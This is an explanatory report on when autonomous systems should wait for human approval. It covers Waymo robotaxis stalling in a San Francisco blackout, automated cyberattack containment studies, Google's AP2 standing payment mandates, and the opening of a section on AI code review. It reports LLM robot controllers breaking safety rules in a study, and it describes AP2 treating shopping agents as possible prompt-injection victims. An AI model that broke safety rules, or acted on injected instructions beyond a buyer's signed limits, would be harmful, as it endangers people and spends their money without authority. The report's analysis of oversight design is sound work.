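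Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later. That is over four crossings for every long stop at a dark signal, even if all the long stops happened at dark signals. Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage but accepted that its delayed answers contributed.

City officials were more concerned about where the cars stopped. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. The incidents included delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructing firefighters at two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco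 over past failures*. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed the hotline.

The two accounts are compatible. Thousands of crossings can go well while a handful of cars in the wrong place do serious harm.

### Why standing still was not a safe default

An agent handling a file or a payment can wait for approval safely enough, but a car that waits in a traffic lane blocks other vehicles. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that if a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, it arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stopping place.

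Smith also speculated that the robotaxi industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays keep growing. Photographs from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If workers answer requests in the order they arrive, they may answer a car that can't move because the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer. Waymo hasn't said how it ordered the requests.

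Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who blamed an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports that view, because traffic signals had been dark for about five hours before the requests surged, so Waymo had time to bring in staff or take some cars off the road.

### What Waymo did not disclose

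Waymo has never published the number of confirmation requests or how long the cars waited for answers. When the commission asked how long the stops lasted before anyone took corrective action, Waymo didn't answer in its filing. Three weeks before that, it had refused to say how many cars stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

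Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any given time, for 3,000 cars. That figure is from February, and there is none for the evening of the blackout. The same post gives the typical one-way delay on the connection as 150 milliseconds to workers in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Unless the outage badly disrupted the network, almost all the waiting must have been for a worker to become free.

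Other companies disclose just as little. For his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say.

### A queue with one person

An invented example can show how the delay grows, even without Waymo's figures. Suppose one person answers requests and takes a minute over each on average, so the most they can handle is 60 an hour. Requests arrive at random, at an average rate of *A* per hour. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the mean time from request to answer, in minutes, is

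60 / (60 − *A*).

| Requests per hour | Share of the time the person is busy | Mean time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 5 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 60 or more | all of it | keeps growing |

Increasing requests from 48 to 57 an hour adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the wait four times as long. Requests arrive at random, sometimes close together and sometimes with gaps between them. The person can't use a gap to answer requests that haven't arrived yet, so they need spare time after each cluster to catch up. They have no spare time at 60 requests an hour and only three minutes an hour at 57, when a small cluster can take most of the afternoon to clear.

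(The model assumes that both the gaps between requests and the handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which short ones are common and long ones rare.)

A large team with a shared queue copes better, because somebody is usually free even when most of the team is busy. But if requests come in faster than the team can answer them, the queue still grows.

### When every car asks for the same reason

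On an ordinary day, cars need help for mostly unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked lorry in one place and roadworks across town. If 800 cars each need a minute of help once every four hours, that makes 200 requests an hour, enough to keep three or four people busy. A cautious manager might have six on duty, who could answer 360 an hour.

Once the power fails, each car needs a confirmation after every ten minutes of driving. If every request were answered at once, the cars would send 4,800 an hour, and answering them would take 80 people. The six on duty still answer 360 an hour. A waiting car doesn't send another request, so the line eventually stops growing, but by then it includes nearly every car. Each car drives for ten minutes and then waits an average of about two hours, so about 740 of the 800 are stopped at any moment.

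Waymo's cars clearly did much better than that. The example shows why staffing for average demand fails, even with a generous margin. The manager had 80% more capacity than the average day required, but demand rose 24-fold. Steady growth can also overwhelm reviewers, but it gives a company weeks or months to hire.

Requests take longer to answer when they arrive in clusters, even if the average number per hour stays the same. In the queue with one person and 48 requests an hour, the mean time to an answer is five minutes. If the same requests arrive in groups of ten, the mean rises to 27.5 minutes.

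Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, worked out how to staff a remote centre when requests come in large groups. In the system they envisioned, a car approaching an uncertain spot would send several simulations of what might happen next, and remote workers would answer them before the car got there. This could spare the car a wait, but it multiplies the requests, so the researchers based staffing on the probability that demand exceeds capacity, not on average demand. They found that a remote centre would still be substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car. They also named disasters as a source of large groups of requests.

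A company could keep enough people on standby for a citywide emergency, but most of them would have nothing to do on most days. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, said at the March hearing that the company could increase its remote staff according to demand. That works if someone anticipates the demand. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also favour extra permit requirements for large fleets, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

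### One decision for a whole district

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests, though it also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents. It said it had set up the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It began giving the cars information about power outages so they could decide more readily for themselves.

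By the end of January, Waymo could mark a region as having a blackout. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Jain told the hearing the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" in a regionwide outage. In its filing, Waymo promised only fewer requests, so some cars may still send them.

Marking a region works like a standing permission. One decision covers every dark signal in the region, and it takes no longer for 800 cars than for one. Each car's own software then decides whether to cross, as it already did at most dark signals, and no person or separate system checks that decision first.

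It is hard to say how much safety this gives up, because Waymo hasn't published the most useful figure, which is how often remote workers told a car not to cross. Remote workers also make mistakes. Markey's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. If workers almost always approved crossings at dark signals, and the cars were nearly always right to go, the confirmations mainly caused delays. Waymo's decision to drop them suggests that it believes this, but the decision also serves its aim of running more cars per worker.

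Waymo also added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. On 20 December, it would probably have gone off around 5 p.m., when the queue was already forming. An alert based on the outage could have come hours earlier.

### Regulators and later stoppages

In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it would protect riders and the public during major disruptions, and in August they approved its expansion into more of California. San Diego's transit agency had protested the expansion, citing the blackout. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) set the protest aside as outside the staff's authority, because the Department of Motor Vehicles judges whether the cars can operate safely on public roads. The approval therefore isn't a finding that Waymo has solved the problem.

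A state law also required companies, by July 2026, to staff a phone line where first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The law addresses the 53-minute hold but doesn't limit how long a car may wait for an answer. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance.

On 31 March 2026, over a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu also froze in Wuhan, trapping some passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), so the cars were probably not waiting for approval. But the outage shows that cars in one fleet can fail together, which is when remote staff would be hardest to reach.

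In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Each standing permission covers only the kind of emergency someone anticipated, so a setting for blackouts doesn't help with floods. In an emergency nobody anticipated, the cars may still all need help at once.

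### Half a second to stop

A car at a dark junction can usually wait several seconds for an answer without harm, but it has to brake immediately if a child runs into the road. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about four metres in the time a signal takes to reach a remote worker in the United States and return, not counting the time the worker needs to look at the picture. Because braking is a side effect, strict approval by a person would make the car wait for permission before it braked.

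An AI model could answer faster than a person, but perhaps not fast enough. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested four models as controllers of a humanoid robot working near people. The safety rules included requirements that the robot halt whenever a person came within half a metre and not move once its camera had disconnected. The model had 500 milliseconds to comply with the camera rule. The main tests used text commands and invented sensor readings, with 500 commands for each model under the conditions shown here.

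| Model | Median time per command | Time within which 95% finished | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.4 s | 13.0 s | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.9 s | 9.9 s | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 s | 8.5 s | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B, run locally | 1.26 s | 1.66 s | 156 |

The fastest model took two and a half times as long as the rule allowed, and it was by far the worst at following the rules. Giving the models a shorter record of the session cut the other three models' median times to between 3.7 and 4.5 seconds. A robot walking at one metre per second would still cover more than three and a half metres in that time.

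These are small, older models, and the times include every sensor check the model made before it finished a command. A model that only approves or blocks actions can be much quicker. The older guard model tested in *SAFETY SENTRY* took 0.15 seconds. But a protective stop has to work every time, so its slowest response matters more than its typical one. Certified protective stops react within milliseconds.

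Bajrami and colleagues conclude that urgent stops must be handled by monitors on the robot itself, which apply fixed rules without consulting a model. Such a monitor can also approve movements, since it can check a distance and block a step with almost no delay. But it can't judge whether the robot is about to hand someone a knife blade-first. An AI model or a person might be able to, and in that case the robot can safely hold still for a few seconds while it waits for the answer.

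## Containing a cyberattack before it spreads

A robot that is unsure what to do can stand still until someone answers, but an intruder can carry on while a security team waits. If the team suspects that an intruder controls a laptop, it can cut the laptop off from the company's network, and if it suspects that a password was stolen, it can lock the account. These steps, called *containment*, can keep a break-in on one machine from spreading to hundreds, but they don't remove the intruder or repair any damage.

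An AI agent can contain an attack within seconds by sending a command to a firewall or a login system. Because the command changes an outside system, a strict approval rule makes the agent wait for permission before sending it. Staging the change doesn't help, since isolation doesn't stop the attacker until it is applied.

### How long defenders have

*Breakout time* is how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine they control to another. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, 65% faster than in 2024. The fastest intruder took 27 seconds. In another case, the intruder began stealing data within four minutes of getting in.

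CrowdStrike sells automated protection, so it has an interest in making human responses look slow. The 27 seconds is also a record, not a typical time. But breakout time can also understate the urgency, because some intruders never need to move to a second machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. To stop the theft, defenders would have had to lock the account.

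In some attacks, one group breaks in and then hands its access to a second group. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from the security company Mandiant, reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. However, the pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

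The median time intruders spent in a network before anyone noticed rose from 11 days to 14, which Mandiant attributes largely to long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers. Waiting half an hour for approval takes up the average criminal's whole breakout time, but adds almost nothing to a 14-day intrusion.

### Seventy-three simulated attacks

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) compared human review with automatic containment in a simulated 200-person company modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own systems. Over a day and a half, the simulation mixed 73 attacks with ordinary work that sometimes resembled them, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage. Detection software combined suspicious events into 114 alerts. An AI model then classified each alert as malicious, benign or in need of review, with a confidence level.

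Under the first policy, a person reviewed every alert. The second policy isolated the machine or account immediately after a malicious verdict with at least 80% confidence, closed the alert after a benign verdict, and sent only the remaining alerts to a person.

| | A person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
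| Reviews a day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions a day | none | 16, of which 2 were wrongful |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast and needed less than a tenth of the reviews, but it contained roughly half as many attacks. One in eight of its actions affected someone doing legitimate work, such as an engineer dealing with an incident. Raising the required confidence to 95% helped only a little, as 1.3 of the 14 actions a day were still wrongful.

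In a real company, a much larger share of the isolations would probably be wrong. The simulation had about 49 attacks a day, which Canale acknowledges is far more than a real company of that size would face. If attacks were 100 times rarer and ordinary work stayed the same, there would still be two wrongful isolations a day, but only one correct one a week. About 7% of isolations would then be correct, instead of 88%.

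### Why the faster policy contained fewer attacks

The detection software noticed only 39 of the 73 attacks, so neither policy could have contained more than 39. The person contained 32. The automatic policy did worse because the AI model dismissed real attacks as benign and nobody looked at those alerts again, not because of its speed. When Canale tested two models as alert filters, one dismissed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks, and the other did so for 17.

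The automatic policy lets the model isolate machines and dismiss alerts without approval. A company could let the model isolate machines on its own but have a person check the alerts it dismisses. By the simulation's figures, that person would review about 60 alerts a day instead of 76, and could catch attacks the model had dismissed. Canale didn't test this combination.

A fixed rule can also limit what the model may dismiss. The system that Canale recommends sends the riskiest alerts straight to people and lets the model close others only if it is at least 90% confident. It also has better detection software. With Google's Gemini 4 as the model, the system lost none of the 127 attacks it detected in three simulations, and four of 128 in three later ones.

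The simulated person's speed depends heavily on the assumed review delays. Canale drew each delay from a distribution based on working hours, so a burst of alerts didn't make anyone wait longer. Real analysts fall behind when many alerts arrive together, as Waymo's remote staff did in the San Francisco blackout. But an analyst already watching the screen might have come close to the automatic policy's speed. The simulation also seems to assume that the person recognises every attack they review, which is optimistic for someone handling 76 alerts a day.

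The total of 32 also includes attacks that the person contained late. Suppose every attacker needed 29 minutes to reach a second machine. The person's median containment time was 28.7 minutes, so they would have contained about 16 attacks in time. The automatic policy would have contained between nine and 17, because at least nine of its 17 containments took 8.9 minutes or less. Human review's large lead would mostly disappear, and the automatic policy might well do better against quicker attackers.

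### Automated defenders on a 37-machine network

People did better in a more realistic test. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, built a network of 37 virtual machines and ran an automated attacker on it for two hours at a time. In many runs, simulated employees sent emails and opened files. A defender could turn a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network, and the automated defenders could act every 30 seconds without approval.

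The researchers ran 134 of these episodes. One automated defender followed a fixed rule of responding to every recognised alert. Two others had learned by trial and error in a simulator, one with false alarms added to its training. Five people with experience of reading security logs each took a turn, and a defender that did nothing served as a baseline.

The score added the harm from the attack to the disruption from the defence, based on how much each machine's secrecy, accuracy and availability mattered. Lower is better. These are the averages with simulated employees present:

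| Defender | Harm from a wide-ranging attack | Disruption from the defence | Total | Total against a more direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Trained agent | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Agent trained with false alarms | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,956 |

All three automated defenders reduced the harm from the wide-ranging attack, but two of them disrupted so much work that doing nothing would have been better. Against the direct attack, which reached few valuable machines, doing nothing was better than using any of the three. Human defenders limited the wide-ranging attack as well as the best automated defender did, while causing less than a tenth as much disruption.

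Nyberg and colleagues report a penalty for disruption without counting wrongful isolations, but false alarms clearly caused much of it. Against the direct attack, the fixed rule's total penalty roughly doubled from 4,721 to 9,525 when the simulated employees were present, because their ordinary work set off alerts. The defenders also had no command to reconnect a machine, so the penalty for one mistaken isolation kept growing until the episode ended.

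The result favours human judgement, but it doesn't show that people can keep up with the fastest attackers. The attacker needed about two hours to reach its goals, and each person had nothing else to do. Only five people took part, and they chose their own actions instead of approving an agent's proposals.

Language models can act much faster than that. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) ran 18 trials in which a model investigated an attack on a small simulated company and could block a network connection with no person involved. A fixed program checked that each request was complete and that the action was on a permitted list. The program was a limited approver because it didn't check whether the connection should be blocked.

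In 13 of the 18 trials, the model blocked the attack 26 to 76 seconds after receiving its first instructions, and the attacker got no further than one machine. In the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files. In four of those, the model didn't submit its request in the required form, and in the fifth it decided there was no confirmed attack. The newest model tested, GPT-5.2, succeeded in all six of its trials.

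Every block hit the attacker's server, but every trial included an attack, so the experiment can't show how often the models would block a legitimate service on a normal day. Also, 26 seconds may not be fast enough to beat the 27-second record, because the clock started only after an alert.

### Isolate first, ask afterwards

Waiting for approval may make isolating a machine useless, because disconnecting the first compromised machine achieves little once an intruder has reached ten others. But isolating a machine by mistake can stop a business, for example by cutting off the server that takes its orders. Paul Nguyen, who runs the security startup Permiso, said in CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* that if "you take down the CEO's email, you're worried about getting fired". He still wants security teams to have more power to act quickly.

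An attacker might also deliberately cause a machine to be isolated by mistake. If certain alerts automatically disconnect a machine, anyone who can trigger those alerts can take it offline. Nyberg and colleagues warn that automated defenders may give attackers new openings.

Whether to act first depends on what a mistake costs in each direction. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *D* the damage an attacker would do while the agent waited for approval, and *C* the cost of a wrong isolation until a person reverses it. Isolating first is better on average when

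*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose waiting half an hour for approval would let a real attacker do $50,000 of damage. If wrongly isolating an employee's laptop for that half-hour costs $50 in lost work, the agent should act without waiting whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 0.1%. If wrongly isolating the order server costs $150,000, the agent should act without waiting only when the chance is above 75%. An agent whose isolations were right 7% of the time could therefore isolate laptops without asking, but not the order server.

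Security teams can apply the same reasoning by letting an agent take reversible steps at once and requiring approval for irreversible ones. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, describe a system with three tiers:

1. The agent reads logs and gathers evidence freely.
2. It takes reversible steps, such as quarantining an inbox, after a separate AI model has checked the reasoning.
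3. It needs a person's approval for high-stakes steps, such as disconnecting a machine or shutting down part of the network.

The agent must also prepare a script that undoes each action it proposes. Before an action takes effect, the system tries it on a copy of the network to catch mistakes such as cutting off a server that every other machine needs. Vallabhaneni and colleagues measured detection and speed, but they didn't test whether these safeguards prevent harm. Their system took a median of 6.3 seconds to show an analyst a recommendation, and the analyst's response time adds to that.

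Disconnecting a machine is irreversible only in the sense that the company can't recover the work or sales lost while it is offline. That loss is a good reason to require approval before disconnecting an order server. Disconnecting an ordinary laptop loses little, and waiting for approval could give an intruder time to reach a second machine. A company would do better to sort machines by how much harm an interruption would do than to apply the same approval rule to every disconnection.

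Acting first doesn't reduce the reviewers' work either, because someone must still check each isolation afterwards. If reviewers fall behind, innocent people stay locked out and *C* keeps rising. A company can limit this harm by capping the number of automatic isolations per hour and listing machines that the agent may never isolate alone. Both measures also limit the damage an attacker can do by provoking false alarms.

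### Which defensive work can wait

If a person has to approve every side effect, an agent can't reliably stop an intruder who spreads within minutes, or lock a stolen account before the thief copies its data. If nobody is on duty at night, the agent may not be able to contain anything until morning. A company can staff the night shift, but even an attentive analyst would struggle to judge an alert within 27 seconds. An automatic approver can be fast enough, but the check in *PocketAgents* shows that it may examine very little.

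Approval is much easier to fit in once the agent has isolated the machine. Wiping the machine, permanently deleting an account or shutting down part of the network can usually wait for a person, who may notice that the alert was false or that the plan would destroy evidence. Removing a spy who has been in the network for weeks can usually wait too. In Canale's simulation, the model's mistakes left attackers alone, so human approval for dismissing alerts would also have helped, though it requires many more reviews.

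Gonen Fink of the security company Palo Alto Networks suggested another division to CRN, with automated responses to known threats and people handling new ones. That makes sense for threats that set off an alert, but new ones often don't. The system Canale recommended detected 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules but only 17% of other types, so neither a person nor an agent would have had an alert to act on in most of the new attacks.

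## Purchases made while the buyer is away

A company can pay someone to approve a security agent's actions at night, but a shopper who approves their own purchases will usually be asleep. Suppose tickets for a concert abroad go on sale at 3 a.m. in the buyer's time zone and sell out in ten minutes. If the agent needs approval at checkout, it sends its request at 3:01 a.m. and the buyer reads it at 7, after the tickets have sold out. A buyer who was awake but stuck in a meeting would miss them too. Late approval is less of a problem when the agent is waiting for a price to fall, since a discount may last all weekend, but some end within the hour.

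Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets the buyer approve purchases in advance by signing a set of limits. The agent may then make a purchase that fits those limits while the buyer is away. Although this is a standing permission, the shop and the company that holds the buyer's card details still check the purchase against the limits before any money moves.

### What the buyer signs

AP2 is an open set of technical rules that agents, shops and payment companies can build into their software. When Google launched it in September 2025, agents usually did not buy anything without the user's manual approval, according to VentureBeat. In the original AP2 roadmap, version 0.1 supported purchases with the buyer present. Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, added purchases with the buyer absent, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. The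 FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for secure logins, now develops the rules in a working group chaired by people from Mastercard and Visa.

The buyer gives permission through *mandates*, digitally signed records that reveal any later tampering. The 2025 version had intent, cart and payment mandates, as described in PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. Either can be open, setting only limits, or closed, authorising one exact purchase.

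A buyer who is present looks at the finished cart and signs the closed mandates, so the purchase waits for the buyer, as with any checkout approval. If the buyer will be away, they sign open mandates beforehand, and the agent later fills in the closed mandates and signs them with its own digital key.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a buyer who wants two concert tickets as soon as they become available, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The main limits could look like this:

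| Limit | For the concert tickets | Who checks it before payment |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The venue's official ticket shop | The shop and the card holder's wallet |
| Items and quantity | Two tickets, from a list of acceptable ticket types | The shop |
| Price | At most $1,000 | The wallet |
| Payment method | One particular card | The wallet |
| Expiry | Noon on the day of the sale | The shop and the wallet |

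(The wallet here is whatever service holds the card details. The card network may check the payment limits too.)

The specification recommends the shortest expiry that gives the agent time to finish. In the documentation's sample purchase of limited-edition sneakers, the permission lasts an hour. The ticket buyer needs about 12 hours, and someone waiting for a price to fall may need weeks. By then they may have bought the item elsewhere and forgotten about the agent, so the documentation also recommends that agents let users manage their active permissions. A buyer can also allow repeat purchases, with a maximum frequency and a total budget.

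AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and they treat the agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code with fixed rules, not an AI model, must therefore run the checks and display the screen where the buyer reads and signs the limits.

### A ticket purchase from instruction to payment

The steps below follow AP2's *Flow Examples*, with invented times and prices.

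1. At 11 p.m., the buyer tells the agent what to buy. The agent repeats back what it has understood and drafts the open mandates.
2. A screen outside the AI model's control displays the limits. The buyer confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and goes to bed.
3. At 3 a.m., the agent puts two tickets in a cart for $940. The shop signs the cart to confirm what it is selling and at what price.
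4. The agent fills in the closed mandates with the exact cart and amount, and signs them.
5. The wallet compares the $940 with the limits and releases a payment token, a stand-in for the card number that is good only for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks the tickets against the buyer's list and starts the payment.
7. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token matches the cart. The agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

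The checks in steps 5 to 7 need no human judgement, so they should take seconds at most. The buyer finds the tickets in the morning.

Suppose the only acceptable seats left cost $1,150. If the agent tries to buy them, the price exceeds the limit, so the wallet returns a signed error and withholds the token, and the shop isn't paid. If the agent instead picks two seats at the back for $300, the price passes the wallet's check, but the shop rejects the order because these tickets aren't on the buyer's list. In both cases, the agent can use the rejection receipt to show that the purchase failed, then try again with another cart.

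### Wishes that the limits cannot express

The buyer also asked to be close to the main stage, but none of the standard limits can express that directly. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines items by their product codes. If the shop publishes a code for each block of seats before the sale, the agent can list the blocks near the stage. Otherwise, the buyer has nothing precise to sign.

Developers can invent new types of limit, but a checker that doesn't recognise one must treat it as failed. The checker can then ask the buyer to come back and approve the purchase in person. A shop can also require this when the request doesn't name a specific product. If the buyer isn't available to approve a ticket purchase at 3 a.m., the agent can't buy the tickets then.

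The protocol is therefore most useful when the buyer can name the exact product. The payment processor Worldline gives the example of one model of sneakers, from one shop, for under €250. A price-drop purchase usually fits too, because the buyer has already chosen the item and is only waiting for a lower price.

### Mistakes within the limits

A purchase can meet every limit and still be a bad one. For example, the agent might pay $990 for seats behind a pillar when better ones cost $700. According to AP2's documentation, the limits bound the worst outcome if somebody manipulates the agent into choosing badly, but they don't guarantee a good choice.

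A dishonest seller can exploit the same gap. The shop's signature proves that it offered a particular item at a particular price, but not that the description was true. Naming one trusted shop helps more than setting a low price limit, which a swindler can easily undercut. The limit is part of the payment mandate, which the shop doesn't normally receive unless it processes its own payments. A seller who saw that the buyer would pay $1,000 might charge exactly that.

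The agent could also buy twice. Two $900 purchases are each within a limit of $1,000 per payment. The rules forbid an agent to reuse a permission unless the first attempt was rejected, but wallets and card networks may refuse the duplicate and don't have to. Agent developers can guard against this by putting the signing key under the control of ordinary code that blocks a second signature.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) similarly notes that an agent using a company card can stay within the spending limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. With only a spending limit, the ticket agent could spend $1,000 on almost anything.

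A buyer who approves the final cart could catch most of these mistakes, or at least the visible ones. Signing limits is more like approving a plan than approving a single action. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than single actions, so buyers may well read the limits with some care. But a buyer who signs the limits at 11 p.m. can't see which seats the agent will choose at 3 a.m.

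Whether advance permission is worth the risk depends on how likely the buyer is to answer in time. Let *s* be that probability, *p* the chance that the agent picks something wrong within the limits, *G* what the right purchase is worth to the buyer beyond its price, and *X* the loss from a wrong one. If the buyer would spot every wrong cart, advance permission is better on average when

(1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)*G* > *pX*.

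Suppose the right tickets are worth $300 more than they cost, the wrong ones lose the buyer $600, and the agent gets it wrong 5% of the time. Approval at checkout is then better only if the buyer has at least an 89% chance of answering in time. Advance permission is clearly better for a buyer who will be asleep, but approval at checkout is probably better for one sitting at a computer when the sale opens. If the item is instead a pair of shoes that costs $20 to return, advance permission is better even for a buyer with a 99% chance of answering in time.

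### Who bears the loss

A party such as the card network decides who pays for a mistake, and AP2 supplies it with evidence. The shop or the agent can produce the checkout mandate and its receipt, while the wallet, the network, the payment processor or the agent can produce the payment mandate and its receipt. A code calculated from the cart links the two sets of records, so an investigator can compare what the buyer signed with what the shop sold.

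The split protects the buyer's privacy but complicates disputes. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Under AP2, the payment side gets the price limit but not necessarily the list of acceptable tickets. To settle a complaint about the wrong tickets, it needs the rest of the record, and the specification does not define how to retrieve that automatically.

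Companies and officials disagree about who should be responsible when an agent's purchase goes wrong. PayPal holds the user, the merchant or the card issuer accountable, not the agent. A New York enforcement attorney quoted by PYMNTS argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Mastercard promises the same protections for agents' purchases as for ordinary card purchases. But *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that when asked who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorised purchase, Mastercard pointed to its record of the cardholder's instructions and didn't name anyone.

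In April 2026, American Express announced that it would cover erroneous purchases by registered agents (Fortune, 2026). American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes this cover as a future benefit for certain US credit cards. The agent must have sent the company the buyer's authenticated instructions, the purchase must deviate from them, and the buyer must first try to return the item where possible. The company may refuse claims about subjective wishes, such as a request for the "best" item.

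That leaves a gap where AP2 buyers most need cover. The automatic checks should already stop most purchases that clearly break the buyer's limits, so the mistakes that get through are mostly purchases within those limits, such as the seats behind the pillar. These don't clearly deviate from anything the buyer signed, and "close to the main stage" may be too subjective to support a claim. The buyer would probably have to rely on the shop's return policy or an ordinary card dispute.

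### What companies required in 2026

Payment companies moved towards advance permission in 2026, while some shopping agents still asked for the last click.

| Product | What the buyer must approve |
|---|---|
| AP2, version 0.2 | Either the final cart or limits set in advance |
| Mastercard's virtual card for agents | Either; the cardholder can cap spending, restrict retailers or require approval before checkout |
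| American Express' tools for agents | The intended purchase, with spending controls |
| Mercury's company cards for agents | Limits set in advance |
| Muse, Meta's shopping agent | The final purchase |

Mastercard introduced its option in September, and Visa was still deploying its own at the time, Sataua reports. American Express describes features still under development. Mercury's cards have the strictest rules on exceptions. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*, a person must create the card, the agent can't raise its own limit, and a purchase beyond the limit fails. An employee, by contrast, could ask the finance team for an exception.

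In a survey commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide, only 7% of US and UK fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance, and more than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them at all. Taste and fit matter for clothes, and some people enjoy shopping for them, so the 7% figure might be higher for concert tickets or printer ink. Price-drop alerts, which 35% selected, were among the shoppers' favourite features. An alert leaves the decision with the buyer and works well enough if the discount lasts until they see it.

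Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, argues in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026) that people will delegate more as they gain confidence through use. Payment companies also have a commercial reason to act before their customers ask, because whoever sets the standards may keep the transactions. The pressure to delegate purchases seems to come more from sellers of the technology than from users, whereas at OpenAI, users of Codex loosened the rules because the approval prompts got in their way.

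There is little evidence yet of how AP2 works in practice. In July 2026, Lumar, a company that analyses websites, found early pilots but no verified use by an outside company in live commerce, and said nobody had independently measured adoption. In August, AP2's own documentation still placed purchases delegated to agents "in the near future". Shopping by agents may be growing faster overall than this suggests. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) quotes Mastercard's head of product, who called the sudden arrival of personal agents such as Muse a "turning point". But Muse still asks its user to approve the purchase, so its growth doesn't show that people are ready to let an agent buy things while they're away.

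## One company's order to double output, and what happened to code review

On many teams, a colleague must approve each pull request before it merges into the shared code, so the author waits once per change rather than once per action. Colleagues are at work to review these changes, but AI can write them faster than people can read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review when an unnamed, mid-sized software company set out to double its output. In June 2025, the company's technology chief emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within twelve months. The company has several hundred engineers and put no limit on their use of commercial AI coding tools. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024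 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

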